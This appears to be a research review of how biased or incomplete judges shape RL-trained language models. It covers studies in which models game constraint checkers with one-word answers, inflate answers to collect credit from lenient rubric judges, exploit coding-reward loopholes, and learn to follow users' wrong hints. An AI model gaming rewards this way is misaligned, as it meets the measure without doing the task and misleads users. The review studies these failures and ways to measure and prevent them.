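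Researchers can reduce the risk by using several evaluators. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three strong judges from different model families to evaluate the trained model, so that the result depends less on any one judge. But a panel doesn't correct a bias that all its members share. Baxi's three judges agreed closely and apparently accepted 24 words as 35. When a constraint can be checked by counting, a program costs less to run than a panel and is more reliable.

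### Holding the answers fixed as well

Once two CHERRL runs diverge, their policies write different answers, so the runs no longer train on the same material. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, avoid this with a simpler procedure. They prepare a pool of candidate answers to each prompt, score every candidate, and fine-tune a model on the highest-scoring one from each pool. Changing the reward can change only which candidates are chosen, because the prompts, pools and training settings stay the same.

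Gaebler and colleagues used job recommendations in their experiment on biased labels. Each prompt describes a person and offers two openings, one in an occupation where at least 90% of workers are women and one where at most 10% are. The same description appears once with a woman's name and once with a man's. Each pool of answers includes a recommendation for each job.

The researchers first had the model rank the answers, which gave them preference labels. To add bias, they then took each label that went against the gender stereotype and flipped it with probability *q*, which they set at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Between 52% and 58% of the labels matched the stereotype at *q* = 0, depending on the model, and all of them did at *q* = 1. Labels flipped at one value of *q* stayed flipped at every higher value, so raising *q* only added bias.

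Gaebler and colleagues trained two kinds of judge on the corrupted labels. Five were ordinary reward models. The others scored each answer on 89 criteria derived from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, then added up the scores using adjustable weights. One criterion measures whether a person's demographic group changes how the model treats them, but not which group benefits. Such a judge can therefore hardly learn to prefer stereotypical recommendations, however biased its labels are.

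With the ordinary reward models, the trained models' recommendations became substantially more stereotypical as the dose rose. The bias also spread to movie recommendations, which were not in the training data. It had therefore passed from the labels through the judge to the trained model, and because the effect grew steadily with the dose, it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. With the criteria-based judges, the recommendations changed little at any dose.

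The two kinds of judge are harder to compare because their training data differed. The ordinary reward models trained on 400 job-recommendation pairs, while the criteria-based judges trained on only half of those pairs, combined with unbiased rankings from three other tasks. The criteria-based judges were therefore exposed to less of the bias at the same value of *q*, which may partly explain their resistance to it.

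Other evidence suggests that the form of a judge affects how much bias it absorbs. In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) found in a synthetic experiment that a judge trained to write out its reasons was less susceptible to biased preference data than one that gave only a number. The experiment tested only the judges, not models trained against them.

### Why gender bias left instruction following alone

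Gaebler and colleagues also tested instruction following with 200 prompts from IFEval, an older test that likewise uses programs to check constraints. Gemma 3 12B mostly scored above its untrained version, Qwen3 14B stayed near its own, and GPT-OSS 20B scored near or below its own. The fine-tuning itself probably produced these differences, since the scores varied comparatively little with the dose of gender bias.

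The test could easily have missed a small effect, because sampling error with 200 prompts is roughly three points either way and Gaebler and colleagues ran each setting only once. But they trained 126 models for this experiment, covering six doses, seven judges and three starting models, so a large, consistent decline would probably have been visible.

The planted biases may explain why the result differs from CHERRL's. Recommending one job instead of another doesn't make an answer longer, change its format or add a postscript, so the bias rarely conflicts with a constraint. A bias without such a feature did no visible harm, which modestly supports the idea that CHERRL's planted features broke constraints directly.

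The training methods also differ, in ways that probably protected instruction following in the Gaebler study. Gaebler and colleagues added general instruction-following examples to every run to preserve that ability, and these made up about 9.5% of the data in the gender experiment. Their models also imitated answers from a fixed pool, which limited the judge to the candidates already in it. In CHERRL, a policy can write a more extravagant version of whatever the judge rewards, get a higher score and build on it. Gaebler and colleagues warn that their results may not hold when a model trains on its own answers.

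Another of their experiments comes closer to testing the popular explanation for overshoot, that training for helpfulness teaches models to ignore limits. The researchers raised the weight on four helpfulness criteria and left the other weights unchanged. The trained models became more helpful and also more willing to assist with harmful requests, so the change in the reward clearly affected their behavior. Their IFEval scores stayed broadly stable across the settings.

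This is some evidence against the idea that any extra reward for helpfulness damages instruction following, but only weak evidence against the specific complaint about overshoot. The prompts in the helpfulness training were harmful requests, where being more helpful mostly means not refusing. The four criteria included caring about the user's situation and engaging with their goals, but none was for long or exhaustive answers. Instruction-following examples also made up 20% of the training data. A much more direct test would use a judge that rewards thoroughness when the user has asked for 50 words.

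### Planted biases and natural ones

CHERRL's biases are much cruder than those of ordinary judges. Each is a yes-or-no bonus worth half the scale, while natural preferences, and natural differences between judges, tend to be smaller, vary by degrees and come several at a time. CHERRL's biases are also easier to spot than a habit such as writing 30 extra words, which leaves no catchphrase to find. Wang and colleagues built an agent that saw only prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, not the bonus. The better of its two versions placed the onset within 20 steps on average, and its largest error was 82 steps, on the gradual format run.

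A smaller bias should generally do less damage, but a modest natural preference for length might affect answers earlier in training than a large planted bonus for self-praise. CHERRL's models tended to find a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature accompanied good work, and longer answers are often better, at least when the prompt sets no limit. This is a guess, because none of the four planted features was length.

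The models were also small, from 4 billion parameters in CHERRL to 20 billion in Gaebler and colleagues' experiments. A more capable model might discover rare bonuses sooner, which would make a biased judge more dangerous. It might also learn to satisfy both the judge and the user. For example, if asked to explain inflation in at most 50 words, it could use 42 for the explanation and eight for a boast that the judge rewards. The bias would then shorten the explanation without raising the violation rate.

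## Training the same model against different judges

The judges that developers use differ mainly in what they check. Researchers can study these differences with a judge swap, in which they train copies of the same model against different judges. Every judge ignores something, and trained models may neglect whatever their judge ignores. If so, a judge that ignores word limits should produce models that exceed them, and a judge that checks only word limits should produce models that meet them without answering the question.

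Researchers have mostly tested the prediction about judges that check only constraints, because a simple program can check them. The models they trained with these judges neglected the question, sometimes completely. This makes the popular explanation for overshoot more plausible, although neglecting the question is a different failure from overshoot.

### Rewarding constraints alone

The AI21 Labs researchers who built *LIFT* trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on IFTrain, a set of constraints and programs that check them, released with *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. The programs don't check whether an answer addresses the question. The model's median answer length on held-out prompts fell from 114 words before training to 28.5 after 180 steps and 18 after 390. By step 390, 38% of all answers had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

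One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution in which no word appeared more than four times. The model's entire answer was "China", which earned full marks.

A one-word answer can't repeat a word, so it always passes. Suppose a proper chapter passes one time in ten. One-word answers then average 1.0 and chapters about 0.1, so training favors one-word answers, even though the programs don't score substance. This omission is harmful because neglecting the question makes the constraint easier to meet.

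The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B on their own dataset, LIFT-Train, which asks for documents on given topics. Most of the reward depends on a language model's judgments of content, such as whether a section explains how a championship began. The median answer stayed between 389 and 533.5 words throughout training, and no answer under 30 words scored 0.8 or more. The judge was lenient, accepting 45 of the 78 answers that human labelers had rejected. Apparently, even a lenient judge of content can prevent one-word answers.

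This comparison changes the data as well as the reward. A request for a document calls for a longer answer than a typical IFTrain prompt, so the tasks explain part of the difference between 18 and 389 words. The fall from 114 to 18 words is better evidence because it occurred within one run. As a control, the researchers trained on a version of LIFT-Train whose prompts had the same form as IFTrain's and again saw no collapse in length, although the topics still differed.

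Each model's scores rose mostly on the benchmark that tested what its reward checked. Training on IFTrain raised the IFBench score by 16.0 points and the score on LIFT's own benchmark by 2.8, while training on LIFT-Train raised them by 0.8 and 39.9 points. On two outside tests of instruction following, the IFTrain model lost 1.8 and 0.8 points and the LIFT-Train model gained 0.9 and 0.3, differences too small to be strong evidence.

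### Changing only the reward

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, ran a cleaner comparison. They trained five models of between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters on the same 95,373 prompts, each with one to five constraints, and changed only the reward between matched runs. (They count a model's reasoning and non-reasoning modes as two models.)

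Training with a reward that only checked constraints raised the average share of IFBench prompts on which the models met the constraints from 27.0% to 44.9%. The average quality of their answers, which a language model rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96, and quality fell in all five models.

The other reward added a small bonus for plausible answers to the request. To measure plausibility, Yoon and colleagues used the frozen reference policy, π<sub>ref</sub>, to calculate how likely each answer would be if the prompt contained only the request, without the constraints:

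$$\ell(y; x) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the request, *y* is the answer and |*y*| is its length in tokens. The formula averages the log-probability of each token given the request and the tokens before it. "China" is an unlikely reply to a request for a chapter, so it gets a low score. Before training, the reference policy had written two answers, one with the constraints in the prompt and one without. An answer that met at least one constraint earned the bonus if its likelihood lay between the likelihoods of these two. If its likelihood was above this range, the answer received no reward.

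With this reward, the models met the constraints on 34.6% of prompts and averaged 4.59 for quality. The fuller results for the smallest model show how much the form of the reward matters.

| Reward for Qwen3-1.7B | Constraints met | Quality, 1 to 10 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Constraints plus bonus within a range | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |
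| Constraints plus bonus that rises with likelihood | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |

When the bonus kept rising with likelihood, the model learned to repeat phrases, because repetition is easy to predict. With the same model, prompts and algorithm, answers averaged 152 tokens under one reward and 1,677 under another, so the reward determined how the answers went wrong.

A language model instructed to look for depth and thorough coverage assigns the quality scores, so it may score short answers too harshly. But it gave its lowest average score to the run with the longest answers, so it was not simply rewarding length.

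A constraint can also make a good answer harder to write, which might explain some of the loss in quality, but not all of it. After training on constraints alone, quality fell by an average of 1.26 points even on prompts where the model had met the constraints both before and after training. It fell by 2.05 points where the model had failed before training and passed afterwards. In one case, a user asked for an explanation of a piece of code, with no word used more than five times. The untrained model met the constraint with a three-sentence explanation, and the trained model met it by answering only "config".

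Yoon and colleagues also used ComplexBench, a test that scores several kinds of requirement separately. Training on constraints alone lowered the score for useful, factual answers in all five models, by 6.3 points on average. The score for format and length, the requirements most like those the programs checked, rose in four of the models, and the average change across all five was a gain of 2.6 points.

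A stronger penalty for moving away from the reference policy protected quality mostly by preventing the model from learning the constraints. With a penalty 50 times the usual size, the smallest model kept its original quality score of 3.98 but met the constraints on only 23.0% of prompts, barely more than before training. The bonus did better because it changed what the reward measured.

For two of the five models, the researchers also replaced the likelihood bonus with one from a language model that judged quality. Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode scored 5.32 on quality and met the constraints on 41.0% of prompts when a stronger model was the judge, compared with 4.95 and 43.3% with the likelihood bonus. The judge had an advantage on quality because it used the same grading instructions as the final evaluation.

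### The same pattern in released models

Yoon and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in three pairs of Olmo 3 checkpoints. Each pair had one checkpoint from the end of DPO and one from after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. In every pair, the later checkpoint met more constraints but gave lower-quality answers.

The Olmo 3 result is what we would expect from the matched runs, but the comparison measures drift between training stages. The later stage used different data and a different algorithm, and it mixed constraint-following with other tasks. A controlled run would start from the same DPO checkpoint and use a reward that also covers the substance of the answer.

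Tülu 3, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, allows a somewhat closer comparison. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* reports that training the model's 8-billion-parameter DPO checkpoint to follow constraints raised its IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 but lowered its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answers, from 33.5 to 21.3. The finished Tülu 3 model went through a different round of reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint and scored 34.5 on AlpacaEval. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't explain the loss, although the two rounds differed in data as well as reward.

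Commercial-scale models can fail in the same way. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 for quality on one request, but when the prompt also asked for exactly five numbers, it returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and scored 2.00. This example doesn't show the cause, because both answers came from the same trained model.

### Does rewarding constraints reduce overshoot?

If overshoot persists because the judge ignores constraints, a reward that checks constraints should reduce it. In *SciIF*, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on science problems with supervised fine-tuning, then used reinforcement learning with a reward weighted 70% on compliance with constraints and 30% on correctness. The model met every constraint on 450 of 541 IFEval prompts, up from 435.

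The researchers examined the 48 prompts that the model failed before training and passed afterwards. The gains were concentrated in constraints that extra text can break, such as word limits, forbidden words and bans on punctuation. In one case, a user wanted an advertisement written entirely in JSON, a structured data format. The original model added an introduction, while the trained model returned only the JSON. The researchers conclude that training suppressed the model's tendency to add helpful extras.

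That may be right, but a net gain of 15 with 48 newly passing prompts means the model also failed 33 prompts it had previously passed. If each of those 81 changes had been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight. The researchers don't break down the 33 new failures by type. If those also mostly involved word limits and forbidden words, a model's results may simply change more easily on those constraints than on others.

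It would also be surprising if the reward taught brevity, because its science constraints require the model to state its assumptions, define its symbols and check its units, all of which add text. The model may have learned a general habit of meeting constraints that carried over to word limits. But nearly half of the net gain had appeared after supervised fine-tuning, before training with the reward began, and the researchers did not train against a second judge. The result is therefore weak evidence that a checker reduces overshoot, and no evidence that an earlier judge caused the overshoot.

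### Weak and strong judges with one rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* studies a less extreme case than a program that ignores the question. It compares two ordinary language models as judges, both using the same written rubrics. Researchers at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions and, separately, on science questions. Within each subject, only the judge differed between runs.

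The judge decided whether an answer met each criterion in the rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both subjects.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge now counted as met but had not counted at the previous checkpoint. They then measured how many of these new credits were wrong:

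$$\text{wrongly credited share} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend.

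A weak judge makes more mistakes on any set of answers, so a higher share of mistakes among the new credits was expected. The rise in that share during training is more informative, because it suggests that the model increasingly earned its reward through the judge's mistakes. The share could also rise if the model ran out of real improvements to make. But the model trained with the weak judge also got worse on HealthBench, an independent medical test. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.316 by step 450.

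In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar divergence with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. On medical questions, that judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model kept rising, reaching 72%, while a stronger judge's score for the same answers peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. They did not vary the training judge, so their result supports the pattern but does not show what causes it.

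In the Scale AI runs, the average answer to medical questions became 4.1 times as long with the weak judge and 2.8 times as long with the strong one. For science questions, the figures were 2.4 and 1.6. Only the judge differed, so this is good evidence that training with a weaker judge can make answers longer than training with a stronger one, although the researchers ran each setting only once.

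The weak judge's mistakes suggest a reason. It often accepted an answer that met only one part of a criterion, treated an implied claim as stated, or gave credit for mentioning roughly the right topic. A long answer that touches on many topics gives such a judge more chances to give credit by mistake. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but about a seventh as often.

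### A strong judge with an incomplete rubric

Answers still nearly tripled in length with the strong judge, and accurate grading alone would not have prevented this. The Scale AI researchers classified the criteria for 500 medical prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, while only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. A model can therefore raise its score a lot by adding material, with little penalty for adding too much.

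By the end of training with the strong judge, the model met 42.5% (by weight) of the criteria that reward an answer for including something, up from 27.6%. Its score on the small group of criteria that require an answer to leave something out fell from 59.4% to 53.0%.

The researchers then asked the panel to compare the trained model's medical answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

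The instructions the panel used when scoring without the rubric may have exaggerated the reversal. They listed conciseness as one of five qualities to score and directed the panel to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. The trained model's overall quality fell by 0.24 points on HealthBench prompts, compared with 1.02 points on the original medical prompts.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, distinguishes a judge's errors from a rubric's omissions and notes that a better judge fixes only the errors. If the rubric doesn't mention a word limit, even a judge that applies it perfectly will be adherence-blind. If the rubric also rewards every additional fact, the judge will have an adverse preference whenever an answer needs more words to include those facts.

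But the Scale AI researchers didn't train a model with a repaired rubric. Their evidence that omissions caused the bloat comes from comparing one model before and after training, and they describe it as correlational. Yang and colleagues kept the same judge but changed the rubric's effect by ignoring a random half or so of the criteria at each step. Late in training, the stronger judge's average score on medical questions was 30.1% with this method and 28.2% without it. On science questions, it was 57.4% with the method and 50.4% without it. The method makes any one criterion harder to exploit, but it can't add a penalty that the rubric lacks.

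### What the opposite failures support

Training against programs that check only constraints produced short answers with little substance. In the LIFT experiment, Qwen2.5-7B's median answer shrank to 18 words. Training against rubrics that mostly reward content produced long answers with too much in them, and the same model's average medical answer quadrupled in length in the Scale AI experiment.

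A fixed habit of the model or a general tendency of reinforcement learning can't easily explain these opposite failures. Both experiments used GRPO, so an algorithm that always lengthens answers can't explain them either. But their prompts differed, so the contrast is only suggestive. The strongest evidence that the judge matters comes from the experiments by Yoon and colleagues and the weak-versus-strong comparison, which each change only the judge. The LIFT comparison also changes the data, and the Olmo 3 and SciIF comparisons change both the data and the training stage.

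Training against a judge of constraints makes models neglect quality, but this doesn't establish that a judge of general quality makes them break word limits. The experiments that change only the reward leave out the most important case. The table gives the average results from Yoon and colleagues. Before this training, their five models met the constraints on 27.0% of prompts and had a quality score of 4.51.

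| | Reward includes substance | Reward ignores substance |
|---|---|---|
| Reward includes constraints | Constraints met 34.6%, quality 4.59 | Constraints met 44.9%, quality 2.96 |
| Reward ignores constraints | Not tested | No reward to train on |

The popular explanation for overshoot is about the condition in the cell marked "Not tested". In the top row, adding a reward for substance reduced the gain in compliance by about 10 points, so the two goals compete. But the models still met more constraints than before training.

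For a blind spot to cause neglect, breaking the instruction must also tend to raise the score. The constraint programs did so much harm because empty answers passed more easily than full ones. A judge that ignores word limits will push a model past them only if it also tends to score longer answers higher, and some newer judges do this much less. So the same blind spot could cause many violations with one judge and none with another.

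The experiments also cover few kinds of model. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that trained a model, and 44 of them used one from the Qwen family. They note that several central results rest on a single training run.

The missing run would use the same prompts and reward only the quality of the answer to the request. If the five models still met the constraints on about 27% of prompts afterwards, the training would have left an existing problem in place. If the popular explanation is right, the figure would be lower. Even with a lower figure, the starting rate of 27% would need its own explanation, because developers had already put all five models through several stages of training.

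## Violations that spread without being preferred

Suppose someone did the missing run, rewarding only the quality of the answer, and compliance fell below 27%. The cause could be that the judge preferred answers that break constraints, but it could also be trait hitchhiking, in which violations spread because they accompany better answers.

Soubki and colleagues compare trait hitchhiking to an experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959. Belyaev bred silver foxes, selecting only for tameness, and within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

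### The Price equation

Soubki and colleagues track such traits with George Price's 1970 equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In their version, the population is the set of answers a model might write, and each training update produces a new generation.

Let ω be the factor by which an update multiplies an answer's probability, so an answer that becomes twice as likely has ω = 2. Let *s* be the answer's trait score, such as 1 if it breaks a word limit and 0 if it doesn't, and let *s*′ be the same answer's score after the update. If 𝔼 is an average over the old policy's answers, the change in the average trait score is

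$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta T &= \mathbb{E}[\omega s'] - \mathbb{E}[s] \\
&= \big(\mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s]\big) + \mathbb{E}[\omega (s' - s)] \\
&= \underbrace{\text{Cov}(\omega, s)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\omega (s' - s)]}_{\text{transmission}}
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because weighting the old policy's answers by ω gives the new policy's average. The second line adds and subtracts 𝔼[ω*s*]. In the third, the bracket is a covariance because ω averages 1, which follows from probabilities adding up to 1 before and after the update.

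The selection term is positive when the update raises the probability of answers that have the trait. The transmission term covers changes in the score given to the same answer. This term is zero for a trait that researchers can read off the answer, because a 140-word answer has 140 words whichever version of the model wrote it. All of the drift in word-limit violations is therefore selection, as long as researchers score both versions in the same way. If they switched from a word counter to a language-model evaluator halfway through, they would create a transmission term unrelated to the model.

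Traits inside the model are harder to track, because training can change how the model represents a concept. When Soubki and colleagues measured internal features, they trained only the layers above the one they were measuring, which kept the transmission term at zero.

The derivation does not depend on why an update favors some answers. Shapira and colleagues' covariance formula for drift is the special case in which ω equals *e*<sup>β*r*</sup>/*Z*. The selection term for violations would be positive if the judge preferred long answers, if the training algorithm favored length, or if the judge rewarded correctness and long answers were more often correct. The equation describes the spread of violations, but researchers need other evidence to find the cause.

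Soubki and colleagues first demonstrated hitchhiking in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Each answer had a hidden quality that set its chance of earning a reward. Some answers also had a trait that did not affect the reward. The researchers kept the reward the same and varied the correlation between the trait and quality. The trait spread when it was more common in good answers and declined when it was more common in poor ones.

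### Learning to follow wrong hints

They then trained a real model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question had four options, and most versions of the training prompts included a user's suggestion, such as "My guess is B." A program gave a reward of 1 for the correct option and 0 for anything else, so the reward didn't depend on whether the model agreed with the user.

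The researchers made the hints right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. They also trained a control model without hints. Each condition had three runs with different random seeds. Each run had 100 updates, and each update used 16 new questions with eight answers to each.

The researchers measured how much the models relied on hints by using 512 other questions and giving each one two different wrong hints. They calculated how much more often a model chose a wrong option when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested a different wrong one. A model that ignores hints scores 0, even if it always picks B, and a model that copies every hint scores 1.

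Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. When the training hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when there were none, changing the hint had almost no effect on the models' answers.

With four options, a guess is right 25% of the time, so a hint with the same accuracy is useless. Copying a hint that is right 50% of the time doubles the expected reward. The researchers also capped answers at 16 tokens, which left little room to work through a sum, so copying may have been the best strategy such a small model could easily find. The program never rewarded the model for following a wrong hint, but the model learned to copy hints in general.

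The reward was identical in all six conditions, so a preference in the judge can't explain why only some models became sycophantic. A researcher who saw only a model trained with 75% hints might attribute its sycophancy to a judge that favored agreement. But training with an unbiased judge would produce the same result, because the original judge had no such preference.

Hint-following differs from floppy ears in that copying the hint was how the model got the answer right. Longer answers could spread in either way, even if the judge doesn't prefer them. Extra words might help a model reach a correct answer, for example by letting it work through the steps, or they might just be common in the kind of answer that tends to be correct.

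The selection terms, summed over training, matched the directly measured change to within 0.033 on average in every condition. This agreement is a useful check on the measurements, but the calculation uses the model's probabilities after each update, so Soubki and colleagues call it accounting rather than forecasting.

### When long answers are more often correct

The same thing can happen with a word limit. In an invented example, a user asks a difficult question and wants the answer in at most 50 words. The reference policy writes 100 answers, and 40 of them break the limit.

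| | Correct | Incorrect | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 words | 36 | 4 | 90% |
| Within 50 words | 24 | 36 | 40% |

The judge gives a correct answer 1 and an incorrect answer 0, regardless of length. If training eliminates the incorrect answers and leaves the correct ones in their original proportions, the violation rate rises from 40% to 60%, because 36 of the 60 correct answers break the length limit. The selection term accounts for the entire rise.

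This judge ignores length, but its scores still average 0.9 for violating answers and 0.4 for compliant ones. To a researcher comparing those averages, the reward gap of +0.5, followed by a large rise in violations, would look like good evidence that the judge taught the model to overshoot.

### Comparing answers of equal correctness

Researchers can expose this by comparing long answers with short ones that are equally correct. The judge in the example gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to incorrect ones, regardless of length, so the gap disappears.

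The next table compares this judge with one that adds 0.5 to the score of any answer over the limit and one that subtracts 0.5. The results after training come from the idealized formula of Shapira and colleagues, with β = 2.

| | Correctness only | Correctness, plus 0.5 for exceeding the limit | Correctness, minus 0.5 for exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward gap | +0.5 | +1.0 | 0 |
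| Gap at equal correctness | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Violation rate (40% before training) | 56% | 77% | 32% |
| Violation rate among correct answers (60% before) | 60% | 80% | 36% |
| Share of answers that are correct (60% before) | 92% | 95% | 88% |

The average gap is misleading for two of the three judges. It suggests that the judge of correctness has an adverse preference and that the judge with the penalty is adherence-blind. The gap at equal correctness gives the right result for all three.

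With the judge that gives long answers a bonus, the violation rate rises by 37 points, from 40% to 77%. Without the bonus, it would rise to 56%, so the preference for long answers accounts for about 21 points of the increase and hitchhiking for the other 16.

Researchers without access to the judge could measure the violation rate among correct answers. In the idealized formula, rewarding correctness alone leaves this rate at 60%, and adding the bonus for length raises it to 80%. This is a weaker test, because real training also changes behavior on prompts and answers that the judge never scored. A model that learns to write at length where it helps may also do so where it doesn't, just as the arithmetic models followed hints that were wrong. Violations among correct answers could then rise even if the judge had no preference for length.

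When testing the judge, researchers should compare answers to the same prompt, because some questions both need longer answers and are harder to get right. They should also use an answer key or an independent grader to decide which answers are correct. A judge that mistakes length for correctness will mark some long wrong answers as correct, so sorting the answers by its own verdicts would hide the bias.

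For open-ended requests, researchers also have to match the answers on everything else the judge is supposed to reward. If only the longer of two correct explanations of inflation mentions interest rates, a judge that prefers it may be rewarding the extra content.

### Blindness as a cause

The judge that scores only correctness does not prefer violations, so such a preference did not cause them. But if it had also subtracted 0.5 for exceeding the limit, the violation rate would have been 32% instead of 56%. Changing only the judge would have prevented the rise, so its failure to penalize exceeding the limit is a cause of the violations in the counterfactual sense.

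People who disagree about whether such a judge "caused" the violations may therefore be comparing it with different alternatives. To test whether the judge rewarded rambling, the relevant comparison is a judge with no preference for length, and the difference here is zero. A developer who wants fewer violations should compare it with a judge that checks the limit, which gives a difference of 24 points.

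The judge with the penalty follows a remedy that Soubki and colleagues suggest but did not test, which is to subtract points for the unwanted trait:

$$\text{new reward} = \text{task reward} - \lambda \times \text{trait score}$$

In the example, λ must be about 0.32 just to keep the violation rate at its original 40%. A smaller penalty would slow the rise without preventing it. With λ = 0.5, the share of correct answers is 88% instead of 92%, because the penalty also discourages correct answers that are long. The formula can only shift probability among existing answers, whereas a real model might learn to write better short ones.

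### Reflection's forecasts from the supervised checkpoint

The Price equation accounts for changes after they happen, but before they pay for a training run, developers want to know which habits will spread. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes an attempt to forecast this from the SFT checkpoint. Beam is Reflection's first model with downloadable weights and has about 501 billion parameters.

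The forecast for a behavior requires two measurements, *p* and *g*. *p* is the share of the SFT model's answers that show the behavior. *g* is the behavior's advantage under the reward, measured as how many standard deviations higher answers with the behavior score than the other answers to the same prompt.

GRPO compares each answer with its group's average. If answers with the behavior lead the others by *g*, they are (1 − *p*)*g* above the group's average, and the others are *pg* below it. In Reflection's approximation, each side's weight changes in proportion to how common it is and how far it is from the average. The behavior therefore gains an amount proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)*g* and the alternatives lose the same amount, so the behavior's log-odds *L* change at the rate

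$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\,c\,g\,p\,(1-p)$$

Here *t* is training time and *c* is a constant for the training recipe. A behavior spreads if *g* is positive, becomes rarer if *g* is negative, and stays as common as it was after SFT if *g* is about zero.

Rare behaviors spread very slowly at first under this equation. If *g* stays constant, a behavior that starts at 1% takes about 17 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 20%.

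The equation doesn't distinguish between violations the judge prefers and violations that spread by hitchhiking. In the 50-word-limit example, *g* for violations is about 1 even when the judge scores only correctness, so the equation correctly predicts that violations will spread.

Reflection fitted *c* on one completed run and reused it for the others. It took the starting measurements from a few dozen groups of scored answers. Its most precise accuracy figure is for a related equation that uses the spread of scores within groups to forecast how much each part of the reward will rise. Across 318 training runs, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. A simpler forecast, based only on the best result the model could reach in several attempts, had a correlation of 0.46. Squaring these correlations shows that the equation accounts for about 62% of the variation in gains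 and the simpler forecast for about 21%.

For behaviors, Reflection reports only that the equation predicted whether a misbehavior would spread or shrink under different reward functions. Predicting the direction of a change is less impressive than predicting its size, but these predictions are more relevant to the causal claim because they concern what happens when the reward changes. The team used them to design filters and reward changes to counter unwanted behaviors such as rigid templates and unnecessary formatting.

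Soubki and colleagues found a similar pattern inside a 2-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics. They tracked 15 internal features, and those that correlated with correct answers at the start generally became more active during training. The change leveled off after three to five of the 20 updates, while training accuracy kept rising. A trait that spreads only because it accompanies rewarded behavior can therefore stop growing before the reward does.

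Reflection's equation may describe the start of a change better than its end, because it has no term for the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In forecasting experiments, Wang and colleagues raised a judge's reward for formatting and found that this penalty affected the level the change eventually reached but not its initial speed.

### Why two measurements may not be enough

Other experiments show that the initial rate of a behavior can be a poor guide to when it takes over. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) trained models on coding tasks whose reward had loopholes and recorded when at least half of a model's answers exploited one. Training rewarded these exploits directly, so they aren't an example of hitchhiking, but they raise the same questions about timing.

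Models that exploited loopholes more often at the start did not always reach the halfway point sooner. The timing also depended on the order of the training prompts, the number of answers per prompt and the learning rate, and it varied between repeated runs of the same recipe. Deng and colleagues therefore built a simulator that learns from earlier runs how the results on one prompt affect behavior on others. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the median timing for eight recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. The predictions had a relative error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five actual runs of each recipe. The error in the estimates from actual runs shows how much the timing varies by chance, so comparing one biased run with one clean run could be misleading.

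Some of Reflection's training tasks required the model to ask a simulated user for missing information. After this training, the model also asked unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The team reduced this habit by adding two penalties to the helpfulness reward, one for unnecessary content and one for withholding an answer. An audit of the reward on the original tasks alone would not have found a fault, because asking questions was the right behavior there.

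Reflection found a real preference for length in its reward model for helpfulness, and subtracted a penalty that grew with the length of the answer. Such a preference can be hard to interpret. In human ratings comparing early, weaker versions of Beam with other models, how fully an answer covered the request most influenced which answer people preferred. For later versions, coverage mattered less and staying focused mattered more. A reward for long answers might therefore start as a fair stand-in for coverage and become a bias as the model improves.

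### Why varied training may favor general habits

Variety in training may also affect which traits spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

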